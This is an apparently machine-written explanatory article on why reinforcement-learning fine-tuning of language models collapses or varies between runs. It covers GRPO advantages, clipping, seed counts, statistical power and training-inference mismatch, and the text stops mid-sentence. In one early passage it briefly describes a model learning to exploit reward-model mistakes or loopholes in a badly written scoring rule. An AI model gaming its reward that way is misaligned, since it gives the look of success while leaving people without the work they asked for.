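# Training instability and inconsistent results in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and the effect of model size and number of training prompts

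## How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model, and what can go wrong

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a stretch of text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights further to suit the work they want it to do. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is one way to fine-tune, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the ability of reasoning models and coding agents comes from this kind of training. However, runs often improve for a while and then collapse, and two runs with the same settings can finish with different results.

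*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book about failed runs and the fixes that worked, distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, from training on scored answers. The scores can come from a learned reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between answers, or from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the final answer. Scores from a program are called verifiable rewards. A reward model makes mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. A program applies one fixed rule, but the model can also exploit loopholes if the rule is badly written.

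### One training step

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a large set-up of the usual kind, on 80 GPUs. A step there goes like this:

1. The system draws 48 prompts from a pool of about 53,000 mathematics problems, less 1,000 held back for validation.
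2. The rollout engine, a program built for fast text generation, runs on 64 of the GPUs and samples 16 rollouts per prompt, 768 in all.
3. A checker strips out the model's reasoning and tests the final answer, scoring it +1 if right and −1 if wrong. For coding problems, unit tests do this job.
4. The trainer, a separate program on the other 16 GPUs, converts the rewards into advantages.
5. The trainer computes a gradient from the advantages and updates the weights.
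6. The trainer sends the new weights back to the rollout engine.

In practice, rollout generation and training overlap, because waiting for the slowest rollout leaves hardware idle. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the rollout engine. The rollouts can therefore be stale, meaning they come from an earlier version of the model than the one they update. The trainer and rollout engine also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights, for numerical reasons.

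The policy can be a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, or a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Khatri and colleagues trained one of each. Teams with less hardware often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. LoRA is the common type.

### Turning rewards into advantages

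A reward of 1 means little until one knows how often the model gets that prompt right anyway. The advantage therefore measures how much better a rollout scored than the average for its prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 algorithm from which most current methods descend, estimates the expected score with a second network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, and uses a group of rollouts for the same prompt. If the $G$ rollouts in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

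$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon_A}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon_A$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

If a prompt has 8 rollouts, 2 correct with reward 1 and 6 wrong with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when successes are rare. Scoring with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages, since the formula removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

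If all eight rollouts score the same, whether all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. This happens often. On a prompt that the model solves one time in sixteen, about 60% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the other rollouts in its group.

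### The clipped objective

Rollouts are expensive, so the trainer often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. The importance ratio accounts for the difference. For token $t$ of rollout $i$ it is

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ the token, $y_{i,<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy that sampled the rollout. Weighting the advantage by this ratio, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, approximates an update on rollouts from the current policy.

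The weighting alone does nothing to discourage a huge change in the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a clip, and GRPO kept it. In the form that Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, use, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

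The objective averages this term over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts in the group, then over prompts. The trainer adjusts the model's weights to increase the objective. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer bound, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. The KL penalty consists of $D_{i,t}$, an estimate of the KL divergence at that token, and $\beta$, which sets its weight.

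Suppose an update has raised a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. If the token is in a correct rollout from the example above, the unclipped term is 1.25 × 1.73 ≈ 2.17 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08. The minimum is the clipped term, which doesn't depend on the weights, so the token contributes no gradient. If the token is in a wrong rollout, the unclipped term is about −0.72 and the clipped term about −0.69. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore keeps the gradient from pushing a good change too far, while still allowing it to reverse a bad one.

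Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, below zero because of one very bad result on HalfCheetah, a running robot. But clipping limits only the objective's incentive to move the ratio and doesn't bound the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Because all tokens share the same weights, gradients from other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio even further.

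The KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before RL, and is zero when the two agree. Many recent recipes, including that of Khatri and colleagues, leave out a KL penalty. Many trainers also log entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are: $-\sum p \log p$ over all possible tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice about 0.06. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time and explores little, so some trainers add an entropy bonus. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together gave the best reward on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones.

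### Why one bad update can spoil the next

In supervised training, the data don't depend on the model, so after a bad update the next batch is as good as it would have been anyway and tends to correct the damage. In RL, the policy generates its own training data. If an update makes the policy repetitive, the next batch consists of repetitive rollouts, more groups end up with identical rewards, and the gradient that might have repaired the damage shrinks. Song and colleagues make the related formal point that, even with perfectly fresh rollouts, the expected GRPO update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, so training may not steadily increase any single quantity.

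Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, tested this fragility by briefly spiking the learning rate once during runs on HalfCheetah. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other RL algorithms that had performed about as well before the spike continued without collapsing. The difference from supervised training is one of degree, though, since the paper also lists loss spikes in the pretraining of GPT-3 and LLaMA, and a divergence in PaLM's pretraining that forced its developers to return to earlier checkpoints.

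In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained each configuration 100 times. In their supervised experiments, which included image classifiers, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the score's range. In reinforcement learning, about 30% of PPO runs failed outright on a simple control task, swinging up a pendulum. That failure rate does not carry over to language models, because these were small networks learning from scratch and a pretrained model starts from a much better place. But when a language model is fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, its outputs still affect the data it learns from next.

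### Four outcomes to keep apart

People use "unstable" for several problems with different causes and remedies. The quickest way to tell them apart is to compare the reward on training prompts with the score on prompts the model never trains on.

| Outcome | Reward on training prompts | Score on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse | Falls steeply within a few steps | Falls too |
| Slow degradation | Drifts down, or rises if the reward is a poor measure of quality | Drifts down |
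| Overfitting to the training prompts | Stays high or keeps rising | Stalls or falls |
| Large run-to-run spread | Differs between repeats | Differs between repeats |

Song and colleagues define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in mean reward on training rollouts, and use validation accuracy to corroborate it. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, reports a clear case in which a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters was trained on only 449 tasks. Between the first five and the last five of 29 logged steps, mean training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Overfitting would not explain the drop in training reward, because an overfitted model would still have scored well on the 449 training tasks.

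A model's reward can collapse even when the model keeps much of its ability. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), the reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed suddenly during training on tool use. The model had begun to confuse the special tokens that mark a tool call, so its outputs no longer had a valid structure, but much of the underlying skill survived.

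Slow degradation is harder to detect, particularly when the reward keeps rising. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model in successive rounds, and its average internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over the first four. But its scores on external tests of agent skills fell after the second round. In the fifth round, a single oversized update stopped learning altogether. The reward part of the loss went to exactly zero, and the KL penalty slowly pulled the policy back toward its reference model. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) found both sudden and gradual decline in an experiment that chained ten runs of 20 steps each. Within a run, coding accuracy rose and then dropped sharply at around step 17. Across runs, the final checkpoint either kept its gains or drifted down.

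A run can also look stable only because it was too short to show a collapse. Song and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, and they call a run stable only for the number of steps they observed.

An overfitted model answers its training prompts correctly, but some of what it has learned about them does not help on other prompts. A faulty reward can produce the same gap between the curves, and regrading some of the training answers by an independent method can distinguish the two. The size of the prompt pool matters because a small pool repeats sooner. At 48 prompts a step, one pass through the mathematics problems of Khatri and colleagues takes more than 1,000 steps, whereas a pool of 449 would repeat every nine or ten steps. Held-out prompts from the same source as the training set can still miss some overfitting. In the same study, runs with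 small batches kept improving on such prompts after they had stalled on outside benchmarks.

A single training curve can't show how much results vary between runs. The variation can be small. Across three repeats of their final recipe, Khatri and colleagues found that the estimated ceiling on the pass rate varied by at most 0.015 either way. It can also be large enough that one run produces a working model and another a useless one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run of Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model in which training accuracy fell to zero. When the researchers started the run again with the same seeds, it did not collapse.

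### Variance in reinforcement learning before language models

Reinforcement learning had these problems before it was used to fine-tune language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on the HalfCheetah task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016) even though the algorithm was the same. They also found that on a hopping-robot task, PPO scored 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one, whose updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, measured by KL divergence. They suggested that a larger network may need a different clip range or learning rate, so the result does not show that size alone lowers the score. According to a follow-up paper, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep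 RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Earlier papers had mostly reported three or five runs, and in at least one case their median scores had probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. A trustworthy median took 50 to 100 runs. Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and averaging the middle half of all scores, which gives a steadier figure from few runs. They also warned that fixing the random seed does not make a run repeatable, because GPU computation is not fully deterministic.

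## How much identical runs differ, and how many repeats a claim needs

Agarwal and colleagues could run each Atari algorithm 100 times because a single run took fairly little compute. A reinforcement-learning run on a language model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and most papers that repeat one use only three seeds. Three may be plenty or almost useless, depending on how much the repeats differ and whether some of them collapse.

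### Why two runs of one configuration differ

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. In the GRPO runs in *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to locate items on a computer screen, the seed controlled which 8,000 prompts were taken from the training pool, their order, and the sampling of every rollout. All the runs started from identical weights, and evaluation always used the model's most probable token, so any difference between final scores arose in training. The seed can also set an adapter's initial values, as in *DAGent* (2026), a paper on training search agents.

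Runs with the same seed can differ too. Computers round after each addition, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a GPU may change the order when the number of requests in a batch changes. Occasionally the difference changes which token is chosen, and then the rest of the rollout, its reward and the next update can all change. Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation by summing in the same order whatever the batch size. In an asynchronous system, runs can also differ because timing determines which version of the model generates each rollout.

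*LODESTAR* (2026) compares the two effects in training a component that adjusts the prompts of a frozen question-answering model. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010. Changing the seed, which altered only the grouping and order of the training questions, gave a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three runs. So rounding and timing accounted for little of the usual spread. The Gemma run collapsed in only one of two attempts with the same seed, which suggests that rounding and timing may matter much more when a run is close to collapse.

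### Noise from evaluation and from the choice of checkpoint

A model's score can also change without any retraining. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition set with 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but with one independent answer to each of 30 problems, a standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the largest are probably ranges. Moving the same model between five computer clusters changed its AIME'24 score by as much as 8 points. The AIME'24 gains reported from RL for several 1.5-billion-parameter models all fell within the range of scores from repeated evaluations of the model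 they had started from.

Evaluation noise is the cheaper kind to reduce. If a model answers every problem $K$ times, the noise from sampling shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so 32 answers per problem bring the 9-point maximum on AIME'24 down to 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small tests. More answers to the same 30 problems don't show how the model would do on other problems, however, and they leave the differences between training runs untouched. If the true score has variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ across seeds and a single evaluation adds variance $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$, then averaging $m$ evaluations of each run gives a total variance of

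$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m}$$

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) separates evaluation noise from training variation for a coding and terminal agent by evaluating one checkpoint twice and comparing it with near-repeats of its training run. Re-evaluation alone changed most benchmark scores by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on one 50-task benchmark by about 11. Scores differed only slightly more between runs, so most of the apparent training variation was evaluation noise.

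Scores also vary between checkpoints within a run. Verma warns against using this variation to work out how many seeds a claim needs, because it doesn't show where another run would end. It also inflates the reported score when researchers report only the best checkpoint. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Verma chose one search-agent checkpoint using about 36 questions per dataset. It scored 66.7% on trivia questions in that small test, but 55.6% when tested on 500 questions.

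### Measured spreads

Five studies, on quite different tasks, each used three seeds per configuration. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write competition programs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with its variant VEPO on mathematics, and *QLPO* (2026) trained models to reason in fewer tokens. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision-language model, starting from either of two checkpoints, to answer questions about images using tools. Khatri and colleagues repeated their final mathematics recipe.

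| Source | Model and task | Spread of final scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, code | Standard deviation under 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B, code | Standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B, mathematics | Standard deviation 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *QLPO* | 3B and 7B, shorter reasoning | Standard deviation 0.4 to 0.7 |
| *PRIOR* | 7B, images and tools | Standard deviation 0.19 from one starting checkpoint, 1.08 from the other |
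| *DAGent* | 8B, search agent | Standard deviation below 1.6 |
| *WinDOM* | Small model, screen items | Highest minus lowest, 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B, mathematics | About 2 either way, on the fitted ceiling |

The figure from Khatri and colleagues is of a different kind. They model the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

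where $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. From the three runs they took ±0.02 as the margin of error on $A$, and they use it to judge whether other recipes, which they ran once each, really have a different ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin. The margin comes from their most stable recipe, though, and a less stable one might vary more.

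Most of the spreads in the table are small, but three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to more than six times that value, so when the measured standard deviation is 0.5 points, the true one could be 3. For the same reason, the smaller spread at 32B than at 7B is only weak evidence that larger models vary less. Many of these figures also come from appendices meant to show that a method is robust, and researchers whose results varied widely have less reason to publish that variation.

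Verma, working with one or a few GPUs, measured a much larger seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 0.05 (5 points). Supervised fine-tuning results can vary that much too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low run, the model failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. They had spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes whose effects were all smaller than this 7.7-point range between seeds.

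Runs with similar accuracy can still produce models that behave differently. In *QLPO*, the accuracy of a 7B model trained with plain GRPO had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but its average answer length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. At 32B, Zheng and colleagues found that the share of hard problems on which a program gave wrong results or crashed varied by 3.3 points in one setting, several times as much as overall accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Under an accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three seeds, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect.

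### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher runs method A and method B with $n$ seeds each, and final scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds for both. Each method's average then has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. By the usual 5% test, the researcher accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain is $\delta$, the measured gain will pass that threshold 80% of the time when $\delta$ is 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

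$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With Verma's $\sigma$ of 5 points, showing a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed.

| Standard deviation across seeds | Seeds per method for a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain | For a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 44 | 98 | 392 |
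| 2 points | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low, because a researcher with so few runs must also estimate $\sigma$ from them. Adding one or two seeds per method corrects for this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a 90% chance of detection instead of 80%, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect would have taken about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

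So whether three seeds are enough depends on how much results vary between seeds. For a 2-point gain, three are nearly enough if the standard deviation is 1 point and far too few if it is 5. A paper that reports such a gain also needs to report its seed-to-seed spread so that readers can tell which case applies.

The formula also assumes one comparison, chosen in advance. Trying many variants and testing the winner makes it more likely that a gain due to chance will pass the test. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), the best GRPO variant for a web agent at first beat the supervised baseline by 3.6 points, but the average gain over six training seeds was 0.6 points.

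Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed if seeds that give one method a high score tend to do the same for the other. The comparison then needs $n = (1.96+0.84)^2\sigma_d^2/\delta^2$ pairs of runs, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-seed gains. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, VEPO's gains over GRPO at 1.5B were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of 0.17. With unpaired runs and the same spread within each method, the standard deviation would have been about 0.76.

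Pairing runs by seed doesn't always help, because two methods soon produce different rollouts even from the same seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on competition mathematics, using three paired seeds. Relative to GRPO, the variant changed first-attempt accuracy by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, a wider spread than the formula for independent runs would predict. The +1.0 came from the seed used in the main experiment, so that run alone would have suggested a gain that the other two did not show. With all three seeds, however, the variant increased the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

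### When some runs collapse and others do not

A standard deviation describes scores well when they cluster around their average. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3B model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With plain GRPO, two of four seeds collapsed and ended at 7.7% accuracy, while the other two reached 43 to 47%. The average, 26.4%, is more than 16 points from any of the results. The standard deviation is about 22 points, so the formula gives nearly 300 seeds per method for a 5-point gain, even though the two successful runs differed by only about 4 points.

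Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, repeated runs with 4 to 32 seeds, more than most studies use. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on arithmetic problems for 500 steps. With correct rewards, four runs from one late-pretraining version started at 2.5% accuracy and ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. They also tried random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Eight of these runs used a slightly later version that started at 13.5%. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the reported average gain implies that the other four ended near where they began. In a further experiment, 16 runs of that later version on fixed rollouts gained 4.5 points on average, but a single run supplied 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total. Random rewards are an extreme case because they don't push runs toward the same result, but they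 show that an average can be far from the result of a typical run.

Both studies are consistent with training having two or more distinct end points, where the one a run reaches depends on chance. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proposes this explanation for 8B agents that earned extra reward for predictions. Some runs got stuck producing little except well-formatted predictions, while a run that escaped gave the best result of its kind in the study. The paper treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only six observations.

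Seeds don't always matter, though. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on stale rollouts with three seeds at each of several learning rates. At each of the higher learning rates, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, and their average rewards before the collapse agreed to within 0.02. At the lower learning rates, none of the runs collapsed. Their settings may have been too far from the boundary between stable and unstable training for chance to matter, whereas the plain GRPO runs on Countdown were close to it.

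Where chance does matter, a few repeats can easily miss the problem. If 30% of runs collapse, the probability that three repeats all succeed is $0.7^3$, or 34%. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. If three out of three runs succeed, that rules out only collapse rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. Even if ten out of ten succeed, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

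With only a few runs, a method that does nothing can easily appear to prevent collapse. Suppose a new method and its baseline both collapse 30% of the time, and a researcher runs each with three seeds. In 23% of such experiments, the baseline will collapse at least once and the new method never will. Detecting a drop in the collapse rate from 30% to 10% with the usual 80% power takes about 60 runs of each method.

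A useful report therefore includes the final score of every run, the fraction of runs that collapsed, and the step at which each one collapsed. The step matters because a method may have fewer collapses only because its runs were shorter. The report also includes the rule for what counts as a collapse, which the researcher should choose before seeing the results, and gives the average score of the surviving runs separately.

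The number of runs a paper reports should also include reruns. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* uses the second attempt for its results after the Gemma collapse, and says so. If a paper replaces a failed run without mentioning it, readers see the score of a successful run but can't tell how many attempts it takes to get one.

### Whether anyone can afford the repeats

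Running enough repeats can take an impractical amount of compute. A single 8B run by Khatri and colleagues takes up to 16,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, comparing two methods with 98 seeds each would take about 3.1 million GPU-hours, nearly eight times the compute of their whole study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they needed but lacked the resources to run that many, even for their largest effect.

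But the spread can be estimated without repeating the largest runs. Khatri and colleagues estimated their margin from three runs of the 8B model and did their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, only once. Zheng and colleagues repeated three of their six reward settings. One of their 7B runs takes about 600 GPU-hours and a 32B run about 11,300, so one 32B run uses as much compute as about 18 7B runs.

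A single run of each method can support a claim if the gap between them is large and runs that use less compute have given a reliable estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma$. To pass the 5% test, the gap has to exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\,\sigma$. That is 1.4 points if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 14 points if it is 5.

Lowering $\sigma$ also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma found that models stored at 4-bit precision had about a third of the standard deviation of models at the usual 16 bits, which cut the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. It isn't clear whether this holds elsewhere, and Verma had to retract an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the 4-bit models were as good as the 16-bit ones.

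Borrowing a spread from smaller or shorter runs is also risky, because the spread depends on the configuration. In *PRIOR*, changing only the starting checkpoint changed the standard deviation more than fivefold. Small models may overstate the variation of large ones if the pattern Zheng and colleagues saw is general, but that error would at least be on the cautious side. Short runs are riskier because they can miss collapses entirely. Khatri and colleagues kept their first comparisons to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours partly because some designs became unstable beyond that point. Repeating runs of that length, however many times, would not have measured how often full-length runs fail.

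## Why the sampling and training programs disagree, and how that makes a run collapse

One cause of training collapse is the training-inference mismatch, in which the rollout engine and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens despite using the same weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, began to suspect it after four GRPO runs failed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, to reason with tools. In each run, training progressed steadily until the gradients suddenly exploded. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so stale rollouts could not explain their failure, and the usual fixes did not help.

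### How the same weights produce two probabilities

Language models usually run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change a total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1, and adding 2 to that gives 3. But adding 0.5 to 2 gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again.

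Each layer of a language model sums thousands of products, and the two programs rarely add them in the same order. They use different kernels (GPU routines for operations such as matrix multiplication) because some of the fastest kernels for generating text don't work for training. Even a shared kernel can give different results in each program, because it may split its sums into different blocks when the size of its input changes. The rollout engine generates one token at a time, whereas the trainer processes a whole rollout at once. The number of requests in a batch can also change the result, as it can between runs with the same seed. These small differences carry through every later layer into the token probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can even send a token to a different sub-network.

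Running the rollout engine at lower precision widens the gap caused by rounding order. Many teams do this, using formats such as the 8-bit FP8, because it makes generation faster. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) also lists bookkeeping errors as a cause of disagreement. An engine that samples only from the most likely tokens may report a probability from before that restriction. A program that converts a rollout to text and back may give the trainer different tokens from those the engine sampled. Both errors are simple to fix by having the engine report the probability it sampled with and pass on the tokens themselves.

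### From one token to a whole rollout

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, define the gap at token $t$ as

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where both programs use the weights that generated the rollout. If $\delta_t$ is 0.1, the trainer's probability for the token is about 11% higher than the engine's.

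Most gaps are close to zero, but a few are large. In one answer that Zhong and colleagues traced, the engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon and a line break. During GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap stayed small in every batch, but the largest gaps came close to 1, a 2.7-fold difference in probability. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and sound, reports even larger gaps. The engine gave some tokens a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave them as little as 0.01, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the same rollout differed by about 0.001. Batches with more of these large-gap tokens also had higher entropy and larger gradients, and a single such token was often enough to make a sequence collapse.

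Large gaps fall mainly on tokens about which the model is uncertain. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show this by writing the ratio of the two probabilities as

$$e^{\delta_t} = p_t + (1 - p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. Suppose $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.5. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the ratio is 1.006, but for one with a probability of 0.1 it is 1.58. In their measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, so the numerical disturbance was about as large for certain tokens as for uncertain ones. Only its effect on the ratio differed. They also found that $\varepsilon_t$ stayed close to zero in a dense model, whereas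 the mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme values.

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so the gaps add up. As an illustration, take a rollout of 8,000 tokens:

- If every token has a gap of 0.001, the gaps add up to 8. The trainer's probability for the rollout is then $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the engine's.
- If the gaps are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{8000} \approx 0.89$. The ratio then typically differs from 1 by a factor of about $e^{0.89}$, or 2.4, in either direction.

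The gaps in the second case are usually much larger than 0.001, but most of them cancel out. A small bias in one direction therefore matters more over a long rollout than larger random errors.

### How a small bias builds up

Li and Liu (2025), in a follow-up to *When Speed Kills Stability*, describe two ways the mismatch can harm training. It can bias the gradient, so that updates point in the wrong direction on average, or make the gradient so variable that training stalls. Marek and Ryabinin explain how the bias can grow from one update to the next.

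Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Training makes each sampled token more likely, but these changes cancel on average if the engine samples A and B as often as the trainer's probabilities imply. If the trainer gives A a probability of 0.50 but the engine samples it with a probability of 0.51, A's probability in the trainer rises slightly on average. If the engine never changed, that probability would stop rising at 0.51. In RL, however, the trainer sends its new weights to the engine after each update. If the engine's error again favors A, the engine samples A slightly more often than the trainer's new probability implies, and A's probability keeps rising.

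For a token sampled at a given point in the text, the expected update is

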